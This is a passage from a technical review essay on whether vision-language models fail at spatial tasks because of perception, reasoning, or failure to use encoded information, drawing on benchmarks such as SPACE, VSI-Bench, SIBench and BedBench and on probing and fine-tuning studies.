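This is much stronger evidence of a perceptual failure than wrong answers are. If the original encoder's features had contained the words in a usable form, training the language model should have taught it to read them. The last row counts against the idea that the conversion destroys the detail, because the same connecting layer and language model handled the information well once the encoder supplied it. The loss therefore seems to happen in the encoder, where better training could in principle prevent it. But the gains didn't carry over to images in other styles, so this training wasn't a general fix.

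The results on hidden words also don't fit well with the idea that models fail because they lose detail. Models read the words better when the researchers shrank the image, which removes fine detail and leaves the broad outline. The Turing Eye Test also tests whether models can read disguised characters, not whether they can tell where things are. It shows that an encoder can miss something obvious to people, but it can't show that this is why models misjudge viewpoints or rotations.

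### The same task as a picture and as text

If models fail because they misread images, giving them the same facts as text should help. The most thorough test of this is SPACE, a set of classic psychological tasks from *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2025). The tasks are presented both as images and as arrays of characters, in which row and column show where something is. Twenty-nine adults answered the multiple-choice tasks without pen and paper. Guessing gives 25% on every task in the table.

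| Task in SPACE | GPT-4o: image | GPT-4o: text | People: image | People: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two grids of dots | 40.5% | 93.5% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Find target symbols in a grid | 70.2% | 98.8% | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| Recall a sequence of taps on blocks | 68.0% | 82.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Judge the angle between two lines (easier in text) | 26.5% | 66.5% | 82.0% | 98.0% |
| Perspective taking | 26.5% | 55.5% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
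| Fit pieces into a square (easier in text) | 27.0% | 50.5% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Mental rotation (easier in text) | 33.3% | 41.9% | 78.5% | 90.0% |
| Estimate distances to landmarks | 31.9% | 33.3% | 82.5% | 76.5% |
| Estimate the direction of a landmark | 29.5% | 28.7% | 82.9% | 66.7% |

Presenting tasks as text instead of images helped GPT-4o most when it had to remember or compare the contents of a grid, where it reached or approached human level. It helped much less with mental rotation, even though the text version used flat shapes and a limited set of rotations in place of Shepard and Metzler's solid figures. GPT-4o completed 21.5% of mazes when they were presented as text, compared with 10.4% when they were presented as images.

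Scores on the landmark tasks barely changed. In these tasks, the model follows a route through a building as a series of small overhead maps, then has to give the distance or direction to the landmarks. GPT-4o stayed close to chance in both formats.

SpatialEval shows the same split between reading a grid and reasoning about a route or map. In *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?*, Wang, Ming and colleagues built the benchmark from questions about a grid of animals, a map of shops and a maze, each available as a picture or as text, and compared language models with VLMs built on top of them. On the animal grid, Mistral-7B scored 62.1% from text, while LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B scored 47.1% from pictures. The gap does not appear to come from image training damaging the language model, because VLMs often beat their language-only counterparts when both received text. On the map and the maze, replacing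 pictures with text generally made little difference, and most models scored close to chance with either format.

### What a better score in text can mean

A character array gives exact coordinates, so it can remove a difficult reasoning step, such as imagining a new viewpoint, as well as a difficult perceptual one.

A rough calculation suggests that this matters more for some tasks than for others. Suppose a model reads an image well enough a fraction r of the time. When it does, it is as accurate as it is with text, and otherwise it guesses. Then:

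image score = r × text score + (1 − r) × 25%

For adding two grids of dots, GPT-4o's scores give r ≈ 23%, which is believable because the model has to read every dot in grids of up to 81 cells each. For perspective taking, they give r ≈ 5%. But when Ramakrishnan and colleagues asked GPT-4o simple questions about the same perspective-taking pictures, it listed the objects correctly 99.6% of the time, and was right about which object was to the left of another or above it nearly 90% of the time. Perspective taking requires more precise positions than those questions do, so 5% is possible, but it is more likely that text also made the change of viewpoint easier.

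Text can help even when it adds no visual information. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), a model named the most common colours in an object made of blocks 35.0% of the time from images alone, but 74.2% of the time when it was also given the counts it had read from those images as text. An improvement with text therefore doesn't show that a model couldn't see.

Other tasks remain hard for models even when the information is given as text, so poor visual perception can't explain these failures. GPT-4o could read SPACE's text maps well. It always gave the correct grid size and its own position, and it located the landmarks correctly 83% of the time, but it scored only 28.7% on their directions. On *MentalBlackboard*, o3 failed about three-quarters of the paper-folding problems given as text.

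A defender of the perception account can reply that text is an unnatural format for spatial facts. In a printed grid, the cell directly below another comes many characters later in the text, and a list of relations may make the reader piece together a layout that a picture shows directly. People's results on SPACE support this reply. When they had to choose the right sketch map after following a route, they scored 100% with image maps but 66.7% with text maps. They could reason about the layout when the maps were images, so the lower score must come from the format. In *MindCube*, models' scores also fell when captions replaced the photographs, particularly when the captions were brief and so left out much of the scene.

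The reply shows that a low score in text doesn't prove weak reasoning, but it doesn't explain the gap between models and people. People scored 66.7% on landmark directions presented as character arrays, more than twice GPT-4o's score, even though this awkward format should suit models better because they learn mostly from text.

### How much of the gap text removes

SPACE has four tasks that have human scores and closely matched image and text versions: adding grids, finding symbols, recalling taps and perspective taking. On average across them, GPT-4o scored 42 points below people when given images and 10 points below when given text. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap fell from 39 points to 8. Replacing images with text removed a little over three-quarters of the gap for each model. Perception probably explains no more than that, since text also helps in other ways, but it could explain more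 if the text format held the models back.

The share of the gap that text removes varies a lot between tasks. Text removed 92% of GPT-4o's gap with people on adding grids and 64% on perspective taking. On landmark directions, the gap shrank from 53 points to 38, but only because people did worse. GPT-4o's score also fell slightly, so there is no sign that perception held it back.

Failing to see can explain most of the gap between models and humans on tasks that depend on reading an exact layout, such as counting, copying a grid or matching shapes. It explains less of the gap on tasks that involve a change of viewpoint, and its role there is less certain. These tests give little evidence that it is the main cause of errors about rotation or direction.

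These estimates come from models released in 2024, and misreading may account for less of the gap in newer models. On SSoN, for example, GPT-6 Astra Pro could usually detect an edit that was clear in a single image, but had more trouble when it had to combine evidence from awkward angles.

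## The case that models fail to reason about space

GPT-4o could usually read the text maps in SPACE but not work out the direction of a landmark from them. Cases like this suggest that the trouble comes after seeing:

1. To answer a spatial question, a model has to work out what is where and then derive the answer.
2. Models often name the objects correctly and place them roughly where they belong.
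3. Their mistakes cluster in the later steps, such as changing viewpoint or imagining a movement.
4. So their main deficit is in reasoning.

The second premise is probably true of strong models. But if a model knows an object's position only roughly, its estimate may not be precise enough to work out how the scene looks from another viewpoint, and the later step would then fail because of the earlier one. Researchers have defended the third premise by sorting wrong answers by cause and running experiments that separate the steps.

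### Explanations of wrong answers about videos

The best-known sorting of this kind is in *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). It uses VSI-Bench, which has over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real indoor scenes. For some questions, the model has to give a count, a distance, or the size of an object or room. For others, it has to identify which of four objects is nearest to a fifth, the order in which objects first appeared, or the turns that complete a route. In the direction questions, it has to imagine, for example, standing by the stove and facing the television, and then say where the stool is.

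Numerical answers earn a tenth of the credit for each of ten error thresholds they pass, from less than 50% off to less than 5% off. An estimate that is 12% off passes eight and gets 80% of the credit, while one that is 42% off passes two and gets 20%.

On a sample of 400 questions, people scored 79% with unlimited time and replays, while the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 48.8%. People got 94% to 100% on the tasks about arrangement and order. The measurement tasks lowered their average, and Gemini came much closer to human scores on those. Newer models still fall short overall. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 53.1% in *Space-X* (2026).

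To find out why Gemini 1.5 Pro failed, Yang and colleagues asked it to explain its answers step by step after it had given them. They then reviewed 163 mistakes by hand and sorted them into four types:

- Visual perception, such as missing an object or taking it for something else.
- Language and logic, including arithmetic.
- Relational reasoning, which covers wrong distances, directions and sizes.
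- Transformation between viewpoints, which covers a wrong overall layout or a wrong perspective.

The last two types, which the researchers together call spatial reasoning, accounted for about 71% of the errors. In one video, the camera panned right from a bed to a window, and Gemini concluded that a person arriving at the bed from the door would turn right to face the window. The person would turn left. Gemini had used the direction of the camera's movement instead of working out which way the person would turn.

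That example fits the reasoning account well, but the 71% depends on a narrow definition of perception, which includes recognizing objects but not judging how far away they are. In another explanation, Gemini estimated the distance between a table and a sofa by counting about seven floorboards and assuming that each was half a metre wide. If it had miscounted the boards, the mistake would have been perceptual, but Yang and colleagues would have classed the wrong distance as an error in relational reasoning. They also left rare and very small objects out of the benchmark to make perception easier, so recognition errors were bound to be less common.

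### What a map adds

The same team tested whether Gemini 1.5 Pro could use a map. In one condition, the model had to place objects on a grid before answering questions about which was nearest. In another, the researchers gave it the objects' true positions.

| Map | Grid | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 46% |
| Drawn by Gemini | 10 × 10 | 56% |
| Drawn by Gemini | 20 × 20 | 54% |
| True positions | 10 × 10 | 66% |
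| True positions | 20 × 20 | 78% |

The sample given to people has 50 questions of this type. If Gemini was tested on those, using its own map gave it only five more right answers. A smaller model, LLaVA-Video-7B, scored 40% without a map and 32% with its own.

The true map is more informative. Giving it to Gemini recovered up to 32 of the 54 points the model had been losing, so most of the loss on this task came from lacking an accurate layout. Errors in comparing distances on a correct map can account for at most the remaining 22 points, and probably fewer, because the map marks the centres of objects while the questions ask about their closest points. The result supports the reasoning account if building a layout from a video counts as reasoning, as Yang and colleagues assume, but the perception account if it counts as seeing.

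In its maps, Gemini got the distance between the closest pairs of objects right 64% of the time but never got the farthest pairs right. Yang and colleagues concluded that it forms separate local models of a space instead of a single global one. Their scoring exaggerates the contrast, though, because it allowed an error of one grid square at any distance, which is 50% of a two-square distance but only 10% of a ten-square one. A model that was always 20% off would be marked right at two squares and wrong at ten.

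*Space-X* offers some newer evidence that models have trouble combining what they see. It describes a system that picks out the relevant parts of a video, records objects and events, and turns the record into explicit relations. With this system, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score rose from 53% to 88% on route planning and from 59% to 87% on order of appearance, and stayed at 73% on object size. But the system also changes which parts of the video the model looks at, so the gains could partly come from better perception. The method in *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (2026) helped less, raising another model's VSI-Bench score from 59.8% to 61.4%.

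### Perception tasks and planning tasks

If reasoning is the weak point, models should do worse on tasks that need more of it. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?*, report this pattern on SIBench, a benchmark that combines about 8,800 questions from nearly 20 existing datasets. They divide its 23 tasks into basic perception, spatial understanding and planning, and conclude that models are competent at perception but consistently underperform on the other two.

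The raw scores partly reflect how easy the questions are to guess. The figures in brackets in the table therefore show how far each model got from chance to a perfect score. The scale ends at a perfect score rather than a human score because SIBench's results include no human scores.

| | Perception | Understanding | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 41.8% | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 | 69.3% (47%) | 61.6% (47%) | 63.0% (51%) |
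| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3% (39%) | 55.6% (38%) | 80.2% (74%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.9% (28%) | 54.3% (36%) | 41.6% (22%) |

After this correction, GPT-5 did about equally well at all three levels, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better at planning than at perception. Only Qwen2.5-VL-72B did worst at planning, and it still did better at understanding than at perception.

Scores also vary more within a level than between levels. On the perception tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% at judging whether an object exists and 42% at identifying object shape. On the understanding tasks, it scored nearly 100% at reading a grid and 27% on "spatial imagination", which includes recognizing a rotated block figure. The planning level has two tasks, and Gemini scored 86% on mazes, which are flat grids, and 39% on routes through real places.

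SIBench therefore gives good evidence that models are bad at some tasks that involve imagined movement, but not that tasks get steadily harder from perception to reasoning. Yu and colleagues warn of "error accumulation", in which a misread object or position spoils every step that depends on it.

### Errors on harder questions

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Where Things Are to What They Are For*, looked for a shift in the type of error rather than in the score. Their SFI-Bench has 1,555 multiple-choice questions about 134 indoor videos. A model might have to count the paintings on the wall with the window, follow a described route and name what is at the end, or find the remote for a particular television.

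The team took 30 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers from each of four tasks and compared the model's chain of thought with the video. They found that errors shifted from perception towards spatial and functional reasoning as the tasks demanded more thought. In one case, the model followed a route by jumping from a chest to a fireplace without keeping track of where it was. The model also tended to assume that any remote in the room controlled the television.

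But perception errors were still common in all four tasks, and 30 errors per task is a small sample. If half of a task's 30 errors were perceptual, the 95% interval would run from 33% to 67%.

Scores on SFI-Bench don't follow the expected order either. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, got 87% on layout questions and 83% on routes, both of which require combining views, but only 59% on counting objects that meet a condition. Such counting involves logic, but also noticing every object and recognizing the ones that appear twice.

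In a further test, researchers replaced the videos with detailed captions that GPT-5 had written itself. Its score on counting barely changed, but its scores on routes and layouts fell from above 80% to between 51% and 56%. GPT-5 must have been using visual information that it hadn't put into words, which suggests that models don't handle these videos by first describing the scene and then reasoning from the description. In another test, the researchers shuffled all the frames of the videos for 200 questions, and GPT-5's score went from 75.5% to 75.0%. It is therefore unlikely that GPT-5 relied much on following the camera's movement from one frame to the next.

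### What sorting errors can show

As in the studies of folding and rotation, the label on an error depends on the benchmark's categories. If a model counts one chair twice because it is shown from two sides, SFI-Bench classifies the mistake as perceptual, while MMSI-Bench has a separate category for failures to match views.

A model's explanation may also be wrong about what caused its answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote its explanations after answering the VSI-Bench questions, so they could be plausible arguments for answers it reached in some other way. A chain of thought written before the answer, as in SFI-Bench, is better evidence because it can influence the answer, though it can still leave out whatever mattered most.

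Even if every error were labeled with its true causes, the labels would not show how many errors better reasoning would prevent. Suppose a model misreads 30% of questions and, independently, reasons badly on 30%, and either failure makes the answer wrong. Then 21% of its answers are wrong through misreading alone, 21% through bad reasoning alone and 9% through both, or 51% in total. Yang and colleagues count an error with two causes as half an error for each cause, which would attribute half of these errors to reasoning. But perfect reasoning would remove only 41% of them, because the model would still misread 30% of questions. To measure the effect of one step, a researcher has to change that step and see how the answers change.

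### Reading a rotated string and predicting it

*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested reading and prediction separately, using pictures of short strings that still make sense upside down. For example, "186" rotated 180° reads "981". Nine small open models had to read 342 such strings and the rotated version of each. They also had to predict, from the original alone, what each string would read after rotation.

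| Model | Read the original | Read the rotated version | Predict the rotated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.3% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 98.8% | 99.1% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B | 96.2% | 96.2% | 2.3% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 95.3% | 96.5% | 6.1% |

No model predicted more than 6.1% of the strings correctly. Since these four models could read almost every string, misreading them can't explain the failure. Models also did badly when Wang and colleagues gave them the strings as text. Prompts that explained the rotation or broke it into steps didn't consistently help.

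This is some of the clearest evidence that models fail after perception, but the failure may not be one of spatial reasoning. A model can solve the task symbolically, by reversing the order of the characters and swapping each 6 for a 9. The standard prompt also told models to reply with exactly the string, so they couldn't work through the task in writing. Stronger models may not share the weakness. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 on two-dimensional spatial reasoning in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), which matches human performance.

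The researchers also used 68 pictures whose meaning changes when they are upside down. Models identified the rotated picture 41% to 59% of the time and predicted it from the original 9% to 26% of the time. This gap is smaller than the one for strings, and part of the difficulty is clearly in recognizing the pictures. When the models could choose the rotated picture from four options, they scored 18% to 26%, about what guessing would give.

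During prediction, Qwen3.5-VL-9B's internal features came to resemble those from reading the rotated string, but its final layers favoured the original string. The model may therefore have computed part of the answer but failed to output it. However, the most similar comparison case also had an image and a prompt that mentioned rotation, so some of the resemblance could come from the question's format.

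### When a tool does the rotating

If models fail because they can't imagine an object turning, a tool that turns it for them should help. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (Hayashi and Hirata, 2026) tested this on 40 rotation problems from SpatialViz-Bench. Each problem shows a stack of cubes and three candidates, one of which can't be a rotation of the stack. GPT-5.2 could send commands such as "left:30" to a program that held the objects as 3D models and returned pictures of the result.

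| Condition | Right answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2, turning the objects step by step | 50.0–62.5% over ten runs |
| GPT-5.2, with advice to look all the way round | 52.5% in one run |
| GPT-5.2, with a command that aligns the objects | 85.0–97.5%, depending on the prompt |
| People, without the tool | 79.2% |

With 40 problems, the 95% interval for a score of 50% runs from 35% to 65%, so step-by-step rotation may not have helped. The model used the tool mostly to inspect each object and describe its parts in words, such as a two-by-two plate with one cube below it. Hayashi and Hirata never saw the model confirm a match by turning one object until it looked like the other. The newer GPT-5.4 did no better, scoring 45% to 52%.

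The last command for GPT-5.2 made the problem much easier by putting all the objects in a standard position, so that matching objects produced identical pictures. The high scores show that the model could compare aligned pictures and follow the instructions, but it could do both without understanding the objects' shapes.

The tool did not close most of the gap, contrary to what a simple version of the reasoning account predicts. It takes over the imagined movement, so GPT-5.2 must have lacked something else that the task requires. Follow-up tests suggest that the model couldn't tell how one view differed from another. Shown an object before and after a 15° turn, it named the direction correctly in one case out of six. In another case, it mistook a downward turn for an upward one because the top of the object was visible. Asked to turn an object until it matched a target, the model succeeded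 in 14 of 80 attempts. VGGT, a specialized network that estimates camera positions from images, worked out the required rotation in 41 of the 80 cases.

Hayashi and Hirata blame missing perceptual abilities, including sensitivity to depth and motion, and a habit of reasoning in words instead of looking closely. The tests don't fully separate these problems from poor planning, since choosing the next turn also requires predicting its effect. But a model that can't see which way an object has turned can't reliably correct a wrong turn, even if it plans well.

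### When more reasoning lowers the score

Asking models to reason step by step can also make them less accurate on spatial tasks. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 13 spatial datasets with and without a prompt to think first. Writing out a chain of thought lowered accuracy by about 3% on average. Seven of eight open models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning also failed to beat their base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

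For Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself, the average fell from 62.7% to 59.7%. The largest drop, from 83.8% to 76.1%, was on CV-Bench's questions about depth and distance, which need little reasoning. On MMSI-Bench, whose questions need several steps, its score rose slightly, from 26.9% to 27.5%.

Yang and colleagues had already found that similar prompts lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's average on VSI-Bench, although step-by-step reasoning helped it on general questions about video. *OVO-S-Bench* reports that chain of thought also hurts performance on streaming video, and likewise concludes that spatial reasoning is the main bottleneck.

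Reasoning before answering does harm partly because models invent details. Kancheti and colleagues replaced each image with a plain grey one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was then the right answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.4% of the time when answering directly but only 43.4% of the time when it reasoned first. Most of the reasoning-trained models did even worse, and one chose it 5.6% of the time. When asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, a model given the grey image described the cave's entrance, gave coordinates for it and concluded that the cave was below the trees.

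The result is weaker for the leading companies' models. GPT-5 scored 69.0% with the prompt and 69.7% without it, while GPT-4o scored 65.6% and 65.1%. GPT-5 may also produce hidden reasoning with either prompt, which would make the two conditions more alike. On SFI-Bench, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with a larger reasoning budget, although the gains levelled off at around 2,000 tokens.

These findings count against the idea that models simply reason too little about space. They don't refute the idea that models reason badly, because extending bad reasoning doesn't tend to make it right. For instance, if a model uses the wrong rule to change viewpoint, writing the rule down won't correct it.

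The grey images undermine any clean division between failures of perception and failures of reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B received the same blank image under both prompts, so the extra false descriptions must have come from the reasoning. On a real photograph, someone sorting errors could easily label such a description a perception failure, even if the model would have read the scene correctly when answering directly. A perception error can also undermine the reasoning that follows, as when GPT-5.2 misjudged a turn and so had no sound basis for its reasoning. At least in these models, perception and reasoning fail together often enough that the share of errors blamed on reasoning can't show which is the main deficit.

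## The case that models have the information but do not use it

A third account of models' spatial errors is that the vision encoder records much of what the task needs, and the language model could reason from those facts if someone stated them, but the facts don't get from the image features into the reasoning. This account covers some results that fit neither a failure to see nor a failure to reason. Small models miscounted the crossings of two lines, although a probe could read the right number from their image features almost perfectly. GPT-5 could apply a rule about camera movement in words but often misjudged the movement in photographs.

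This could happen in two ways. A model may be unable to turn its features into a correct statement, such as "three red blocks". Or it may state the fact correctly when asked, but not use it to answer a different question.

### How a probe works

Most of the evidence for this account comes from probes. To train one, researchers run images with known answers through a model, save its internal features and leave the model itself unchanged. A linear probe multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

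score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b

Suppose f₁ grows as a cup moves right across the picture, and f₂ does the same for a plate. With weights of −1 and 1, the score is f₂ − f₁, which is positive whenever the cup is to the left of the plate. Real features contain thousands of numbers, and training finds weights that give the right answer as often as possible. The researchers then test the probe on new images.

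A probe's high score on new images shows that the fact can be reliably recovered from the features with a simple calculation, but not that the model does this calculation. In the example, the features record two positions, but the probe compares them. The probe also learned its weights from labelled examples that the model may never have seen.

A low score shows even less, because a different probe, or one with more training examples, might succeed.

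### Counting coloured blocks

BedBench, a benchmark from October 2026, combines probes with other tests on the same objects. Most of its thirteen tasks show two views, from opposite sides, of an object made of 10 to 15 blocks. The team tested twelve open models and four proprietary ones: GPT-5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Thirty volunteers each answered one question per task. The table gives the highest model score on each task.

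| Task in BedBench | Always giving the most common answer | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the blocks of each colour | 1.0% | 7.2% | 93.3% |
| Name the most common colour or colours | 9.0% | 37.0% | 76.7% |
| Count all the blocks | 34.0% | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| Count the different colours | 24.0% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Say how many blocks two objects share and how many only one has | 5.0% | 2.0% | 23.3% |
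| Find the wrong projection among three | 37.3% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Choose the object that matches three projections | 51.0% | 71.0% | 86.7% |
| Say whether two touching blocks share a colour | 51.0% | 67.0% | 86.7% |
| Find the wrong projection of a scene with several shapes | 37.3% | 43.7% | 46.7% |
| Count the floors | 43.0% | 77.0% | 70.0% |
| Say whether any silhouette is symmetrical | 58.0% | 61.0% | 53.3% |
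| Say whether the object fits in a given box | 50.0% | 91.6% | 73.3% |
| Say whether any column is more than three blocks high | 77.0% | 90.0% | 63.3% |

The best models clearly beat people on the last two tasks, and the best model's score is within the human confidence interval on the three above them. Always answering "no" would also beat people on columns, which makes that result less impressive. Across all tasks, people averaged 70.0% and the best single model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 51.5%.

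On projections of a single object, Qwen3.5-27B did best. GPT-5 scored 33.0% at a high reasoning setting, no better than guessing.

The largest gap is in counting the blocks of each colour. Without extended reasoning, the open models counted only 32.5% of the colours in an object correctly, so the task's exact-match scoring isn't the main reason for the low scores. The models were much more likely to count too many blocks than too few, possibly because they counted blocks twice when both views showed them, though the team didn't test this. Asking about one colour at a time barely helped.

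The team then examined Qwen3.5-27B more closely.

| Condition | All colours counted correctly |
|---|---|
| Model, original views | 3.0% |
| Model, with the blocks drawn as separate flat tiles | 52.4% |
| Probe reading the features that the language model receives | 65.0% |
| Model, original views, after fine-tuning | 68.6% |

The tiles show that the model can count coloured squares fairly well. Most of its remaining errors came from calling a gold tile yellow, and its score rose to 89.8% when the team treated those two colours as one. But switching to tiles removed the hidden blocks and also removed the original layout and the need to combine two views. As the team acknowledges, the test therefore can't show which of these had caused the model's earlier errors.

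The comparison between 65.0% and 3.0% favours the probe, which had trained on 800 labelled objects. After the model trained on the same 800, it did about as well. The probe was also a small neural network that learned which patches to use, so it could do some of the counting itself. Simpler probes, trained on about 80 objects with the features of all the patches averaged, got every colour right at most 3.5% of the time. Those results alone might have suggested that the encoder hadn't recorded the counts.

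The fine-tuning result is stronger evidence than the probe. The team trained only the language model and left unchanged the vision encoder and the connecting layer, so the features must already have contained enough information to get 68.6% of the objects right. The encoder therefore doesn't seem to be the obstacle for most of these block counts, although it was for the disguised words in the Turing Eye Test.

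### Correct counts that don't reach the next answer

The fine-tuned model mentioned earlier also shows that a model can fail to use a fact it has learned to state. It named the most common colours far more accurately from its own counts in text (74.2%) than from images (35.0%). For objects whose colours it had counted perfectly, the scores were 99.4% and 40.8%. The model could therefore produce the right counts and compare them, but often didn't do both when answering from the images.

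Fine-tuning may have taught the model to count only when a question takes one form. If so, the counts weren't available inside the model when it was asked about the most common colour. It also had to answer without extended reasoning, so it couldn't write the counts down first.

Extended reasoning helped with some tasks and hurt others. The team gave Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B different limits on reasoning length and averaged their scores.

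| Task | No reasoning | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the different colours | 49.0% | 56.7% | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Find the wrong projection | 51.5% | 49.6% | 45.9% | 45.8% |
| Count all the blocks | 37.4% | 20.7% | 20.3% | 19.8% |

A model can list colours in words as it finds them, but words are less useful for keeping track of how two views of an object fit together. The team also read a sample of written reasoning and found a misreading of the picture in 42 of the 44 cases that ended in a wrong answer. This seems to support the perception account strongly, although a model could also misdescribe something its encoder had recorded correctly.

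### Recognizing a fact and reasoning from it

Models also have trouble combining two steps outside spatial questions. *Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models on simple logic puzzles. A puzzle might give the fact that Bob is curious and the rule that curious people are purple, and ask what follows. The rules were always written, while the facts could be given as text, speech or a labelled diagram.

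The models averaged 94.5% when all the facts were in text and 65.3% when they were all in diagrams. But in a separate test, three of the models recognized the facts almost perfectly in every format. Prompting them to list the facts first and then reason from the list substantially raised their scores.

Another version required three facts to reach the answer. The models scored 73.2% when all three were in diagrams, but 52.0% when one was in text, one in speech and one in a diagram. The difficulty must have come partly from combining the formats, because if diagrams were simply harder to read, the mixed version should have been easier.

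These diagrams contain labels, which a model can easily copy into words. The same two-step method would help less with BedBench's coloured blocks, because most models would start from a wrong list. *Compose and Fuse* therefore supports the idea that models have trouble combining recognition with reasoning, but it provides little evidence about how well they extract positions or shapes from an image.

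### Models compared with their own encoders

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open VLMs with their own vision encoders on six tasks, including judging depth and matching points between images. An encoder can't answer in words, but researchers can read an answer from its features, for example by choosing the point whose features best match those of the reference point. The encoders did far better than the complete models, which often scored close to chance.

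Fu and colleagues considered three explanations:

- The visual information might fade as it passes through the model. But probes at every layer did about as well as the encoder.
- The prompts might be badly worded. Training a few extra prompt tokens helped slightly, with little further gain after the first one to five.
- The language model might not be using the information. Fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the connecting layer, and did the most to reduce the models' bias towards particular answer letters.

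The comparison somewhat favors the encoder, because the researchers choose a way of reading its features that suits the task, while the VLM has to work out from the question what to compare. Still, the results make the encoder an unlikely cause of these particular failures.

In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) used pictures with no objects to recognize. Each shows a pattern of blue dots and a red copy with a different position, angle or size. One question was which way the red dots should move to line up with the blue ones. Four open models scored 47% to 52%, near chance. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 77% to 83%, and 30 people scored 84% to 94%.

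Probes on the encoders identified the direction of the change with 83% to 85% accuracy overall. They were almost perfect for changes of position and size but scored only 57% to 78% for rotation, so part of the models' difficulty with rotation may begin in the encoder. Gazak and colleagues also probed the open models' final layers at the point where they produce the answer. These probes distinguished left from right with 80% to 86% accuracy, even though the models' answers were close to chance. When the dots' coordinates were given as text, the models scored about 40 points higher.

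Fine-tuning then raised the small models to about the level of the leading ones. Training only the earlier layers of the language model achieved nearly all of this gain, while training only the last layers achieved at most 17% of it. Before training, a probe could already read the direction from the final layers, but the model couldn't use it to answer until the earlier layers had changed how they represented it.

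### Changing the features to see if the answer changes

A probe reads features without changing them, so it can't show whether they affect the answer. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, tested this by altering the features of ten open models. They asked which quarter of a photograph contained an object, and averaged the features at the word that named it, separately for each quarter. They then pushed the features from one quarter's average towards another's:

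new features = old features + α × (target average − source average)

α sets the strength of the push. If this push makes the model switch to the target answer more often than a random push of the same size does, the features must influence the answer.

The push had almost no effect in the early layers, although earlier research had found information about position there. In the middle and later layers, it made models switch to the target answer up to 33 percentage points more often than a random push did. A model can therefore hold information about position for many layers before that information affects the answer.

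The prompt "Let's think step by step" nearly eliminated the immediate effect in eight of the ten models. Asking the models to describe where they saw the object restored it in all ten. The first result may help explain why chains of thought can lower spatial scores, but the information might also reach the answer later or by another route. Wang and Xu repeated the test in three models after the chain of thought, just before the final answer letter, and the push again shifted the models toward the target answer. In Janus-Pro-7B, the model with the largest immediate effect, the push didn't change the accuracy of full written answers.

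### Whether models look in the wrong place

Attention maps show how strongly a model draws on each patch of the image as it answers. If a model attends to the wrong patches, it could miss information that the encoder recorded. *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) reports that a small Qwen model's attention narrows to the relevant region in simple scenes but stays spread out in complex ones, where it also makes more mistakes. But complex scenes are harder in other ways, so the spread-out attention may not cause the mistakes.

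Models also make mistakes while attending to the right place. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B often attended to the right region, such as an animal's legs, but still gave a wrong count that reflected what it had learned about such animals. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) examines cases in which a model chooses correctly between two spatial relations but makes a mistake when the question offers a third, even though the model's attention stays on the same two objects.

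Attention maps are also a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested the older model LLaVA-1.5 on questions about whether an object was present. In about 15% of the failures examined, the model's attention was tightly focused on the relevant object. In about 22% of the correct answers, its attention was scattered, mostly because the question was about the whole scene.

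Weaker attention to the image also does not mean that the model is not using it. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026), attention to the image fell by 35% to 46% when models wrote out their reasoning, but also by 27% to 33% when they wrote meaningless filler. Switching off the parts of the model that attended most strongly from the answer to the image changed none of the answers that followed a chain of thought.

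Experiments that alter attention give better evidence. *Attention in Space* (2026) reports that few of a model's attention heads (the units that carry out attention) specialize in spatial tasks. Disabling those heads lowered accuracy, and strengthening them raised it. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) proposes that position information might get lost because the image features can be so large that the position codes have little effect when the model computes attention. Scaling the features down improved spatial answers. Both results suggest that models contain spatial information that has too little influence on their answers.

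### How far the gains carry over

Large gains from fine-tuning can come from a narrow skill. In *Sophon*, training on dots in an x–y grid didn't help at all with dots in polar coordinates, which give a distance and an angle. Training on rotation alone left accuracy on rotation at chance. PURESPACE's specialist networks were also narrow. Fine-tuning on SSoN produced a much smaller gain, and that gain came from using the benchmark's own kinds of edit.

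BedBench's fine-tuning carried over somewhat better to other tasks. Training on colour counts raised the same model's score by 24 points on counting the different colours, 17 on naming the most common ones and 7 on spotting touching blocks of the same colour. These tasks are closely related, though, and the gains were smaller on tasks less like counting.

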